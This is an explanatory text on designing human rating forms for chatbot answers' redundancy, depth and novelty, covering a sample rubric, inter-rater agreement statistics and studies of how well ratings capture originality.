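Raters who judge repetition across a conversation need to know whether they are seeing every turn. Thoppilan and colleagues told raters to assume that the text showed everything the two speakers had ever said to each other. Without such an instruction, one rater may imagine an earlier conversation in which the user already heard the same advice, and another may not.

To help raters judge novelty, a developer could show them five answers from the current chatbot next to the one they are rating. But an ordinary answer may look good beside five that are very similar to each other, so raters should score its depth before they see the others.

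Wu and colleagues showed raters a human-written answer so that everyone would interpret an ambiguous question the same way, though they note that their method doesn't require one. Raters still had to check facts against the passages. For novelty, a single reference answer could do harm if raters treat it as the target. One score in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) measures how close a chatbot's turn comes in meaning to a reference turn. That is a reasonable way to measure imitation, but an original reply would score badly. If raters see a reference answer at all, the form should state that a good answer may be completely different.

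It is usually best to hide from raters who or what wrote a text. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) collected 320 comparisons in which people chose the more creative of two texts without knowing that both came from AI models. Raters may guess anyway, but under the slop guidelines, recognising AI writing is not a reason to call a text bad.

### Yes or no, a scale, or a choice between two

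Redundancy fits a yes-or-no question fairly well, since a passage either repeats an earlier point or it doesn't. Finch and colleagues compared question formats by counting how many of the six pairings of four chatbots showed a statistically significant difference on each measure. Three pairs differed on the redundancy label. On consistency, the nearest equivalent among the other measures, two pairs differed when raters gave scores from 1 to 5, and one differed when they chose the more consistent of two conversations. This is weak evidence, because the test used only 32 conversations per chatbot and consistency covers more than repetition.

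Developers can use a pilot to find out how finely people can judge a quality. In the pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, participants could use a five-point scale for similarity in meaning but found the same scale confusing for style, so the researchers reduced style to three levels. They settled on a yes-or-no question for whether a reply was reasonable. They had considered asking which of two replies was more reasonable, but concluded that making people choose adds noise if they see both simply as reasonable.

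Asking raters to choose between two answers is more useful for qualities that come in degrees and have no obvious unit. Ismayilzada and colleagues used this method for overall creativity in their final test. Rating each answer on a scale can reveal that both are shallow, which a choice between them cannot, and a developer can still turn the scores into preference pairs afterwards. Ismayilzada and colleagues made their training pairs this way, treating the higher-scoring of two responses to the same prompt as the preferred one, based on their creativity scores.

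A scale works only if raters agree on what the numbers mean, so each point needs an anchor, a short description of what that score means. Anchors are easy to get wrong. On Yoshida and colleagues' scale for naturalness, 5 is "very natural" and 1 is "very unnatural", but the middle point is "somewhat undesirable", which describes desirability rather than naturalness and is already negative. In the slop guidelines, the annoyance scale runs from 1 for the most annoying passages to 5 for the least, so a hurried rater could easily use it backwards.

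The form can also list what raters should ignore. Yoshida and colleagues asked people to rank replies on qualities such as empathy, and told them to disregard naturalness and fluency. Length is the obvious thing to disregard when rating depth.

### Who should rate

Lay raters most resemble ordinary users, and with enough preparation they can apply a detailed rubric. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) reports a test with two people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Before scoring 191 items, they received descriptions of the scale points and worked examples, and took a comprehension check. Their scores closely matched those of the researchers, who had scored the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The test concerned advice that loses sight of what the user wants, so lay raters may not do as well on novelty or depth.

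Finding good raters can be harder than training them. Finch and colleagues tried three groups: university students, workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 125 people chosen by the annotation company Surge for their past work. After two weeks, only the Surge group had finished labelling five trial conversations. Too few students took part, and most of the Mechanical Turk workers failed the training. Finch and colleagues offered the Surge group about $20 an hour and the others $10, so pay may partly explain the difference. Wu and colleagues did find capable raters on Mechanical Turk. They reviewed about 70 attempts at a qualification task, picked 15 people, and paid about $16.50 an hour.

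Novelty and depth are harder to judge in specialist subjects. Someone who has never studied medicine may find a standard textbook explanation both novel and deep. A comparison set partly solves this for novelty, because a rater who doesn't know the field can still check whether a point appears in five other answers. Judging depth requires knowing what people in the field take for granted, so it is better to use experts for that question.

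Developers sometimes do the rating themselves, as in NoveltyBench. They understand the definitions better than anyone, so their labels are useful for training other raters. But they may fill gaps in the instructions without noticing, so at least some labels should come from people who know only what is on the form.

### A sample form

The following example form is for rating one answer to the prompt "How can I spend less on fuel?" A developer should pilot it before relying on it. The comparison set is five answers from the current chatbot. Suppose together they suggest keeping the tyres at the right pressure, accelerating gently, driving more slowly on motorways, removing the roof rack, and comparing prices at filling stations.

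The instructions to raters are: "Rate what the answer contains as if it were true. A separate part of the form covers accuracy and safety. Ignore length, formatting and tone."

Question 1 is about redundancy and reads, "Highlight every passage that repeats an earlier point in the answer without adding to it, and mark the text it repeats. Then choose a level."

| Level | When to choose it | Example |
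|---|---|---|
| None | You highlighted nothing. | Each suggestion appears once. |
| Some | The answer repeats one point, once. | The answer mentions tyre pressure at the start and again in a closing summary. |
| Heavy | The answer repeats several points, or repeats one point more than once. | The closing summary goes through all the suggestions again. |

"Does the answer also repeat something from earlier in the conversation that the user did not ask to hear again? Yes or no."

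**Question 2: Depth.** "Find the suggestion that the answer explains best, and rate that explanation."

| Score | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer gives no reason. | "Do all your errands in one trip." |
| 2 | It gives a reason that most people would think of themselves. | "You'll drive fewer miles." |
| 3 | It explains a cause or consequence that most people would not think of. | "A cold engine burns more fuel, so several short trips use more than one long one." |
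| 4 | It does what a 3 does, and also explains when the reason matters most or least. | "You'll save most in winter, and very little if the engine is still warm from the last trip." |

**Question 3: Novelty.** "Now read the five comparison answers and the list of suggestions in them. How much of the answer you are rating is new compared with these?"

| Score | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
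| 1 | Every suggestion is on the list, perhaps in other words. | "Check your tyres and go easy on the accelerator." |
| 2 | Every suggestion is on the list, but the answer adds a practical detail to at least one. | "Check your tyres once a month, before driving, while they are cold." |
| 3 | At least one suggestion is not on the list, but no more than half are new. | The answer suggests checking the tyres, accelerating gently and combining errands. |
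| 4 | More than half of the suggestions are not on the list. | The answer suggests combining errands and working from home one day a week. |

The comparison answers come last so that they cannot affect the scores for redundancy and depth. The redundancy levels have names instead of numbers because a high number would mean a worse answer on redundancy but a better one on the other two questions. The depth score depends on a single explanation, so adding ten more tips without reasons does not raise it. For other kinds of prompt, the developer would have to replace "suggestions" with whatever matters to the user, such as the plot of a story.

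Raters will also need practice answers that are strong in some of the three qualities but weak in others. A list of the five usual tips, with a long paragraph on how to follow each but no reasons, should get a 1 for depth. A two-sentence answer about errands and cold engines should get a 3 for depth and a 4 for novelty. An answer whose only advice is to fill the tyres with helium to make the car lighter should also get a 4 for novelty, but fail the separate accuracy question.

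## Measuring whether raters agree

Two people can follow the same form carefully and still score an answer differently. If one gives the explanation about cold engines a 3 for depth and the other gives it a 1, the developer can't tell which score to train on. Developers have several people rate the same sample of answers, preferably in a pilot, and measure how closely the scores match. Raters can share a mistake, so matching scores aren't necessarily correct. But if scores depend mostly on who gave them, a model trained on them will learn little about the answers.

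### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters chose the same label. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, give this figure for 1,634 chatbot turns from the ABC-Eval conversations, each labelled separately by two people. The two agreed 93.5% of the time on whether a turn was redundant. The figure is high partly because raters labelled only about 7.9% of turns redundant. Two people who ignored the text and answered "redundant" at random 7.9% of the time would still agree on about 85.5% of turns, nearly always because both had said no.

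Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item. D_e is the average disagreement after shuffling the ratings at random among the items. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree no more than shuffled ratings would, and negative when they agree less. For redundancy, the raters disagreed on 6.5% of turns and shuffled ratings would disagree on 14.5%, so alpha is 1 − 6.5/14.5, or about 0.55. This value follows from the statistics that Finch and colleagues report, which also imply that at least one rater flagged about 180 turns and both flagged only about 75.

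A comparison with another label shows how misleading raw agreement can be. The raters agreed on whether a turn was empathetic only 77.1% of the time. But they applied that label to 38% of turns, which makes agreement by chance much less likely, so alpha is about 0.51. The two labels differ by 16 percentage points in raw agreement but only 0.04 in alpha.

Alpha also works for rating scales, where it counts a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Some studies instead report Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa, which correct for chance in a similar way. The choice often matters little for simple categories. In *PerSo* (2026), where three people labeled speakers' beliefs, emotions and intentions, Fleiss' kappa and alpha never differed by more than 0.003.

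Other corrections for chance agreement can give very different values when a label is rare. The raters in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) answered yes to the question labelled "Complete" in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa for this question was 0.411, but Gwet's AC1 was 0.846 because it estimates chance agreement in a way that depends less on how common each label is. Both values are correct, but AC1 is high mainly because the raters agreed on the many cases where the answer was no. A developer who wants to train a chatbot to stop repeating itself needs to know whether raters agree on the few turns that do repeat something, so alpha is more useful here.

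Both annotators in *PairPref* (2026) judged that all 400 of the user preferences they checked were still valid. Their agreement was 100%, but kappa was undefined because shuffling identical labels would also give 100% agreement. They might still have disagreed about an invalid preference if they had seen one. A pilot for a redundancy question should therefore include many examples of suspected repetition, even if this makes the sample unlike ordinary traffic.

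Scales have the same problem when most answers deserve similar scores. *PerSo* reports no agreement coefficients for its ratings of answer quality, because most of them were near the top of the scale. A simplified formula shows why this matters:

reliability of one rating = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters)

V_answers is the variance between the answers' average scores, and V_raters is the variance between different people's ratings of the same answer. If both are 1, the reliability is 1/2, or 0.50. If the developer keeps the same raters but gives them only similar answers from one chatbot, V_answers might fall to 0.25. The reliability would then be 0.25/1.25, or 0.20, even though the raters are just as careful as before. Such a drop is likely in a project on novelty because mode collapse may leave the chatbot's answers with almost no difference in originality.

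### Averaging several raters

Averaging several people's ratings cancels out some of their disagreement. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k raters from ρ, the reliability of one:

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.20, the average of three has 0.60/1.40, or 0.43, and the average of ten has 2.00/2.80, or 0.71. Each additional rater helps less than the one before. Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target T:

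k = T(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − T))

To reach a target of 0.70, a common minimum, a question with a ρ of 0.20 needs ten raters. A question with a ρ of 0.036, the lowest figure for originality in the studies below, needs about 63. If a rating takes one minute and raters earn $15 an hour, ten ratings of an answer cost $2.50 and 63 cost $15.75. Over 10,000 answers, the difference is more than $130,000.

Using alpha as ρ in this formula is an approximation. Alpha counts differences in strictness as disagreement, so two raters who rank every answer identically have an alpha below 1 if one of them always scores a point lower. When the same people rate every answer, these differences affect all the averages equally and can't change their order, so the averages rank the answers more reliably than the formula predicts. When each answer gets a different set of raters, as in most large projects, differences in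 strictness do add noise, and the approximation is better. The formula also assumes that raters err independently. If they all mistake length for depth, adding more raters won't remove that error.

The approximation is close in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, where alpha for a single grade on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.571. With that alpha, the formula gives a reliability of 0.80 for the average of three raters, and the reliability of the panel's average was 0.802.

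Deleting outlying ratings is a much less honest way to raise agreement. *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (2020) began with four ratings for each of 900 chatbot responses and an alpha of 0.431. It then looked for outliers within each group of four and removed 895 of the 3,600 ratings, about one per response. Alpha rose to 0.815, and the paper concluded that the data were reliable. But this procedure would raise alpha even if the ratings were random. Suppose four people label answers yes or no by tossing coins, and the developer deletes the odd one out whenever the other three agree. Alpha rises from 0 to about 0.43. Removing a careless rater's work is reasonable if the evidence of carelessness comes from elsewhere, such as failed test questions, but removing ratings because they disagree assumes that the majority is right.

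### Agreement on each quality

The lowest agreement on originality comes from Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*. They tested whether models write worse stories when the user reveals the requirements one message at a time. Three unpaid volunteers read 50 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written them or how it had received its instructions, and each scored every story from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Alpha was 0.232 for craft, 0.213 for how well the story suited its genre, 0.201 for structure, 0.077 for characterisation and 0.036 for originality. Two raters gave a story the same originality score 30% of the time, and their scores differed by 1.05 points on average.

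The Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of the three originality scores a reliability of only about 0.10, which is probably too low. Singh and colleagues also had language models score the stories, and these scores correlated with the volunteers' average for originality at 0.437. Except by chance, a measure with a reliability of 0.10 can't correlate with anything above √0.10, or about 0.32. Chance may explain the higher correlation, since its 95% confidence interval starts at 0.269. Another possible explanation is that some volunteers were stricter than others. That would lower alpha, but it wouldn't change the order of the averages, because all three volunteers rated every story. Even with generous allowance for this, one person's originality score was a very poor predictor of another's. Three volunteers are also a small sample for any general claim about how well people agree on originality.

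Raters agree much more about redundancy, with the alpha of about 0.55 calculated above. By the same calculation, redundancy ranks third among the nine yes-or-no labels in that dataset, behind factual errors (0.65) and ignoring the user (0.57). Self-contradiction is the lowest, at about 0.40. The remaining disagreement about redundancy probably includes cases like one in the paper's sample conversation. The user says they would like to get a dog or two one day, and the chatbot might then ask, "Would you want to get a cat or a dog?" The user has more or less answered this already, but a lenient rater could consider the question new.

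The same conversations also have ratings on 1–5 scales, which Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) analyse in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*. Among the annotators from Surge, alpha ranged from 0.13 for grammar to 0.41 for informativeness. It was 0.36 for consistency, the closest match to redundancy. This supports the finding by Finch and colleagues in the original ABC-Eval paper that people could apply most of the yes-or-no labels more reliably than the scales. The comparison somewhat favours the labels, though, because a label covers one turn, whereas a score covers a conversation of about 30 turns, and raters may weigh the good and bad parts differently.

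The evidence on depth and interest is less direct. Informativeness in that study means giving "unique and non-generic information" that is specific to the conversation, which combines novelty with something like depth. Alpha was 0.41 among Surge annotators, 0.41 among three chatbot developers, and 0.26 among students who had not taken part in the conversations. But when Finch and colleagues compared ratings across groups, alpha ranged from −0.30 to 0.16. It was lowest between the developers and those students, who disagreed more than would be expected by chance. Each group may have its own idea of what counts as generic. The groups were small (eight students, for example), so the exact values are uncertain, but agreement within one pool of raters may not carry over to another.

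Engagingness, the measure closest to interest, had an alpha of 0.26 among the Surge annotators and 0.12 among the students. Interest was also an exception in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), which collected ratings of chatbots that recommend things to users. Alpha averaged 0.436 across all the qualities rated, compared with 0.327 in an older dataset, and agreement was higher on every quality except how much the chatbot interested the user.

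Developers routinely train on labels that are not much more reliable. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) had several people redo comparisons that each had only one label in an existing dataset. Alpha was 0.25 for these ordinary preference judgments, and the new choices matched the original labels 59% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The raters in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* agreed on the better answer in 72.1% of cases, for a kappa of 0.421.

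The table applies the Spearman–Brown formula to these results, treating each alpha as the reliability of one rater.

| What people rated | Alpha | Average of three raters | Raters needed for 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy of a turn, yes or no (Finch and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Informativeness of a conversation, 1–5, Surge annotators (Finch and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.68 | 4 |
| Engagingness of a conversation, 1–5, Surge annotators (Finch and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.51 | 7 |
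| Preference between two answers (*Tracing How Annotators Think*) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7 |
| Craft of a story, 1–5 (Singh and colleagues) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 8 |
| Structure of a story, 1–5 (Singh and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.43 | 10 |
| Originality of a story, 1–5 (Singh and colleagues) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 63 |

The studies used different texts and raters, so small differences between rows mean little. The gap between redundancy and originality is too large to dismiss, although part of it may come from the volunteers or the stories.

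Low agreement on single items is less of a problem for a developer who only wants to compare two systems, since averaging over many items also reduces noise. Singh and colleagues still found that stories written from complete instructions scored 0.46 points higher on craft on average. For originality, the difference was 0.19 points, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Finch and colleagues likewise found that groups that disagreed about individual conversations mostly saw similar differences between the chatbots on the 1–5 scales. The developers were the exception.

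### Twenty-five raters per answer

Most preference datasets have too few labels per item to show how opinion divides. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues describe a dataset with 25 labels per item. They took 50 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time," from Infinity-Chat, their collection of real users' prompts. For each request, they gathered answers from many models, sorted them into 15 clusters of similar answers and picked one from each. Twenty-five people then rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings. In a separate task, 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers per prompt, giving 12,500 more labels.

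The raters came from Prolific and were required to have English as their first language, at least 100 completed tasks on the platform, and an approval rate of at least 99%. Gross carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement on each item by Shannon entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the share of raters who chose each option. It is 0 when all 25 raters choose the same score and 2.32 when five raters choose each of the five scores. Most comparisons had entropy towards the high end of the range, and for some pairs the raters spread almost evenly over all the options, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. The 1–5 ratings showed a similar pattern.

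Entropy exaggerates some of these disagreements because it ignores the distance between scores. If half the raters give an answer 4 and half give it 5, the entropy is 1. It is also 1 if half give the answer 1 and half give it 5. For comparisons, Jiang and colleagues also use a measure that ignores how strong each preference is:

disagreement = 1 − (larger side + half the ties) / all raters

If 12 people prefer the first answer, 8 prefer the second and 5 call it a tie, each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, so the disagreement is 1 − 14.5/25, or 0.42. An even split gives the maximum of 0.50.

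These ratings are for overall quality, so they don't show how people's opinions would differ on originality or depth. They do show what information a developer loses by collecting only one label per pair, which is still common. In the example, a single rater would have a 48% chance of preferring the first answer, a 32% chance of preferring the second and a 20% chance of seeing no difference. The recorded label would look just as certain as the label for a pair on which all 25 people agreed.

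### Why creativity researchers report higher agreement

Psychologists who study creativity often report much better agreement. Many use the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. Several experts in a field independently rate a set of works, such as collages or poems, using their own sense of what is creative and comparing the works with one another. Reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.90 are common in this literature.

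Much of the difference arises because the published reliability is usually that of the whole panel's average rather than of one judge. If ten judges together reach 0.80, the Spearman–Brown formula, solved for a single judge, gives 0.80/(10 − 9 × 0.80), or about 0.29. That is close to the 0.23 that Singh and colleagues found for craft but far above the 0.036 for originality, so averaging does not explain the whole gap there.

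The task probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Judges in the consensual technique see all the works, so they have a common basis for deciding what is unusual. The volunteers in Singh and colleagues' study saw the requirements and two stories at a time. One task asked for a story about an android on a generation ship who believes she is the last living human. With no stated comparison set, regular readers of science fiction may find such a story predictable while others find it striking.

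More specific questions may also help raters agree. *AlienBench* (2026) breaks novelty down into concrete features, but it measures agreement between AI judges, not people. These judges have often learned from similar text, so they may agree with each other more than human raters would. The ABC-Eval results are better evidence that people agree more when they look for something specific, but those results concern faults like repetition, which are easier to identify than originality.

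Agreement can depend as much on who the raters are as on what they are asked. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) had people look for arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, although the task and guidelines were the same. The batches with high and low agreement differed only in who labelled them, not in topic or timing. A single alpha from three raters, such as the one for originality, could therefore have been quite different with three other raters.

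The ABC-Eval pilots show how easy it is to confuse the effect of the raters with the effect of the task. After Finch and colleagues split the labels into smaller tasks, alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.49. But the second pilot also had a larger share of graduate-level annotators. Among them alone, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50, so the smaller tasks seem to have helped less than the overall figures suggest. Even this comparison is rough, because only a few people took part and the conversations differed between pilots. When the researchers later introduced training, the annotators who passed its final test agreed only slightly more than the whole group (0.45 compared with 0.43).

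Agreement also depends on how much the works vary. Collages by different people may range from careless to brilliant, whereas models given the same specification may all write competent, similar stories. A developer can test for this by adding some deliberately ordinary and some deliberately strange answers to the pilot. If alpha rises sharply, the raters can recognise large differences in originality, but the chatbot's own answers are too similar to rank. In that case, the developer should get the model to produce a wider range of answers before paying for more raters.

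### Error and taste

Raters may disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different things. A tired rater who misses a repeated paragraph would probably label the response differently the next day, while a rater who dislikes puns will give them low scores every time. Neither alpha nor the 25 labels per item in Infinity-Chat can distinguish these cases. Jiang and colleagues describe the disagreements as individual preferences, which is plausible for metaphors and jokes, but some raters might have given different labels if asked again.

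To test whether disagreement comes from stable differences between raters or from error, a developer can have each rater score some of the same answers again a week or two later, without seeing the earlier scores. Suppose that, after subtracting each rater's average to remove differences in strictness, different people's scores correlate at 0.20 and the same person's two scores correlate at 0.70. Then about 20% of the variation reflects differences between answers that raters see alike, another 50% reflects stable differences in how people judge the answers, and the remaining 30% is error. If the same person's scores correlate at only 0.25, stable differences account for 5% and error for 75%. Alpha could be equally low in both cases. Raters who remember their earlier scores will look more consistent than they are, so long gaps and large batches are better.

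*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) estimates inconsistency without repeating any items. It divides the variation in each person's ratings of items on the same theme by a random baseline for that person, so a ratio of 1 means the person was no more consistent than random. Most people in the PluriHarms dataset were below 1, but they ranged from fairly consistent to nearly random with no separate cluster of bad raters, so screening out a few careless people would not have removed most of the inconsistency. The ratio overstates error somewhat, since two items on the same theme can deserve different ratings.

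The distinction matters because error and taste need different remedies. Clearer examples, shorter sessions and more raters all reduce the effect of error. More raters also give a more precise average when tastes differ, but that average may describe nobody. Suppose half of the raters always give a surreal joke a 5 and the other half always give it a 1. With enough raters, its average will settle at 3, the same as a joke everyone finds passable. A chatbot trained on these averages would not learn to prefer the surreal joke, although half of its users would love it. Developers should therefore store every rating with an anonymous code for the rater, not just the average or the majority label. They can then check whether the same raters side with each other on many answers, a pattern random error would not produce.

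## Checking whether the ratings measure what they claim to

Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong. Ten people might rate a fuel-saving tip as highly novel because none of them knows that motoring guides have included it for decades. To check validity, a developer needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as an earlier text that an answer copies or the result of trying out an idea.

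### Elaborate answers

A detailed answer can seem more original than its central idea. Psychologists often test originality by asking for unusual uses of a common object. One chatbot suggested turning a shoe into a "Portable Zen Garden". Those three words give the whole idea, but the chatbot also described the sand, the pebbles and a tiny rake made from toothpicks.

Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, tested how much such detail affects scores. They used 4,813 suggested uses for a shoe or a fork, 1,265 from psychology students and 3,548 from ChatGPT-4o. Two trained raters, who did not know where the answers came from, scored the full answers from 1 to 5. OCSAI and CLAUS, two language models fine-tuned on earlier human ratings, also scored them, as did ChatGPT-4o. The researchers then cut each answer to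 its core idea and had the three automatic systems score it again.

| Scorer | ChatGPT, full answer | Students, full answer | ChatGPT, core idea | Students, core idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 1.99 | 2.04 | not scored | not scored |
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.66 | 2.77 | 2.63 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.03 | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.49 | 2.72 | 2.06 | 2.41 |

The students' figures are midpoints between the averages Domanti and colleagues report for the more and less creative halves of the students. All three systems scored ChatGPT's full answers higher than the students'. When given only the core ideas, ChatGPT-4o scored the students' higher, CLAUS scored the two groups equally, and OCSAI still scored ChatGPT's higher, by about two-thirds of the earlier gap. Domanti and colleagues conclude that the advantage for machine answers disappears once elaboration is controlled for. But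 they compare ChatGPT with only the more creative half of the students, chosen using each system's own scores, which makes the comparison easier for the students to win. When all the students are included, the result for OCSAI is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Some of the drop in scores may also be deserved, because a detail such as a rake made from toothpicks could itself be original.

The human raters gave ChatGPT's full answers no advantage, so detail may sway trained people less than it sways software. This is weak evidence, because 94% of their scores were exactly 2, so the scores barely separated one idea from another despite a reliability of 0.93. Domanti and colleagues leave the question of whether elaboration biases people to future work. A developer could test this in a pilot by giving one group of raters the full answers and another only the core ideas.

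Elaborate structure can hide ordinary content in longer texts too. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) used automatic measures to compare 1,375 human essays with 1,000 AI essays. The AI essays scored about the same as the human ones on depth and on how unusual the structure of their arguments was. But their claims scored about a fifth as high on rarity (0.037 compared with 0.170). The final scores, which combined these measures with others, did not differ significantly between the two groups. A single originality score from human raters could also hide a difference in how rare the claims are.

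### Undetected copying

People can judge novelty only against what they know, and even specialists know only part of their field. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran a large blind comparison of research ideas in natural language processing. They paid 49 researchers to write one idea each and had a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate others on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style. In a small test, experts could not tell the rewritten human ideas from the AI ones. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10.

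The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference remained significant when Si and colleagues averaged the scores by idea or by reviewer. The human ideas were probably not their writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot. The AI ideas were also longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902, so the extra detail may have raised their scores. Reviewers agreed on which ideas were among the best and worst only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

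Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were copied and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' program, the four AI ideas that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten example papers from the AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. The experts gave a 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 if it took a significant part from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the people who wrote the earlier papers to confirm the match.

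Those authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents, of which seven had been scored 5 and five had been scored 4. The figure is 36% if cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors are included. Two of Si and colleagues' four examples were among the confirmed cases. One proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", and the reviewers in the original study had not noticed that this was the weighted adjacency matrix of a 2023 paper under a new name.

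The 24% is not an error rate for novelty ratings in general. Gupta and Pruthi had no human-written proposals for comparison, and people also reinvent old methods. Experts who expect copying may see too much of it, and in four cases the earlier papers' authors lowered the score by two points or more. Some researchers would also consider combining two or three existing methods ordinary research, so the seven point-by-point matches are the clearest cases. Even so, a document that expert reviewers had accepted as new failed when another expert looked for its source. The instruction to search probably mattered as much as the expertise.

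Finding the source was also the hard part for software. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers and tested whether automatic tools could catch them. Given both the copy and the original, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to find the original through an academic search engine, they caught 69% and 51%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copies it checked. Newer models may well do better. But human raters probably face the same difficulty, so it makes sense to show them likely sources instead of relying on their memory.

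Showing raters example ratings may make them less likely to compare an answer with others. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025), participants who saw examples of rated solutions before judging originality relied more on how clever a solution was than those who saw none, and less on how uncommon it was or how far it departed from the obvious. They also made fewer comparisons in their explanations. Examples could therefore raise agreement between raters while making the scores a worse measure of novelty.

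Researchers also use expert opinion as a standard for testing language models. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluates models partly by how well their comments on the novelty of 1,684 conference papers match the human reviewers' comments. A model could do well on this test and still miss every source that the reviewers missed.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

An idea can also score well because nobody has yet found its flaws. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the earlier study. They randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones within the researchers' preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers on the results. Then 58 reviewers scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

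| Average score, 1–10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were lower on each measure, but none of these differences was statistically significant when the analysis used one average score per idea. The study therefore shows that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better.

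The fall in effectiveness scores is unsurprising, since the first reviewers could only guess whether a method would work, and one AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain. Si and colleagues did not let the researchers substantially change the methods, so the ideas were about as different from earlier work as before. The second panel may have recognised more similarities to earlier work, because its members had a full paper to read and spent 53 minutes on a review, compared with 32 in the first study. But disappointing results may also have lowered their opinion of the whole project, including its novelty. Their overall scores correlated highly with all their other scores, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the later novelty score, like the earlier one, does not measure novelty alone.

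For individual ideas, novelty scores before and after were almost unrelated, with correlations of −0.02 for AI ideas and −0.08 for human ideas. With so few projects, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily have gone unnoticed, and disagreement among reviewers would weaken any correlation. Still, a developer should not assume that an expert's first impression of a new idea will match a later, closer assessment.

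Chatbot developers can often do this kind of check more easily. They can cook a sample of the unusual recipes, run the unusual code, or ask users a week later whether the advice worked. A separate group should score novelty without seeing these results, so that a recipe's failure doesn't lower its novelty score.

### Confident wording

The studies of research ideas used only experts, so they don't show how lay raters would compare with them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) makes this comparison for factual errors and repetition, but not for novelty. The researchers had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some answers cautious, confident, simple or complex. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully labelled 300 of them themselves. The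 table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found an error, excluding answers that refused the request.

| Style of answer | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Repetition, crowdworkers | Repetition, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
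| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 15.2% |

The researchers found more factual errors in confident answers than in ordinary ones, but crowdworkers found only half as many. The researchers also found about twice as much repetition in confident answers as in ordinary ones, while crowdworkers found less than half as much. In complex answers, the researchers found three times as much repetition, and crowdworkers noticed no increase. People agree fairly well about redundancy, but this may be partly because they overlook the same repetitions.

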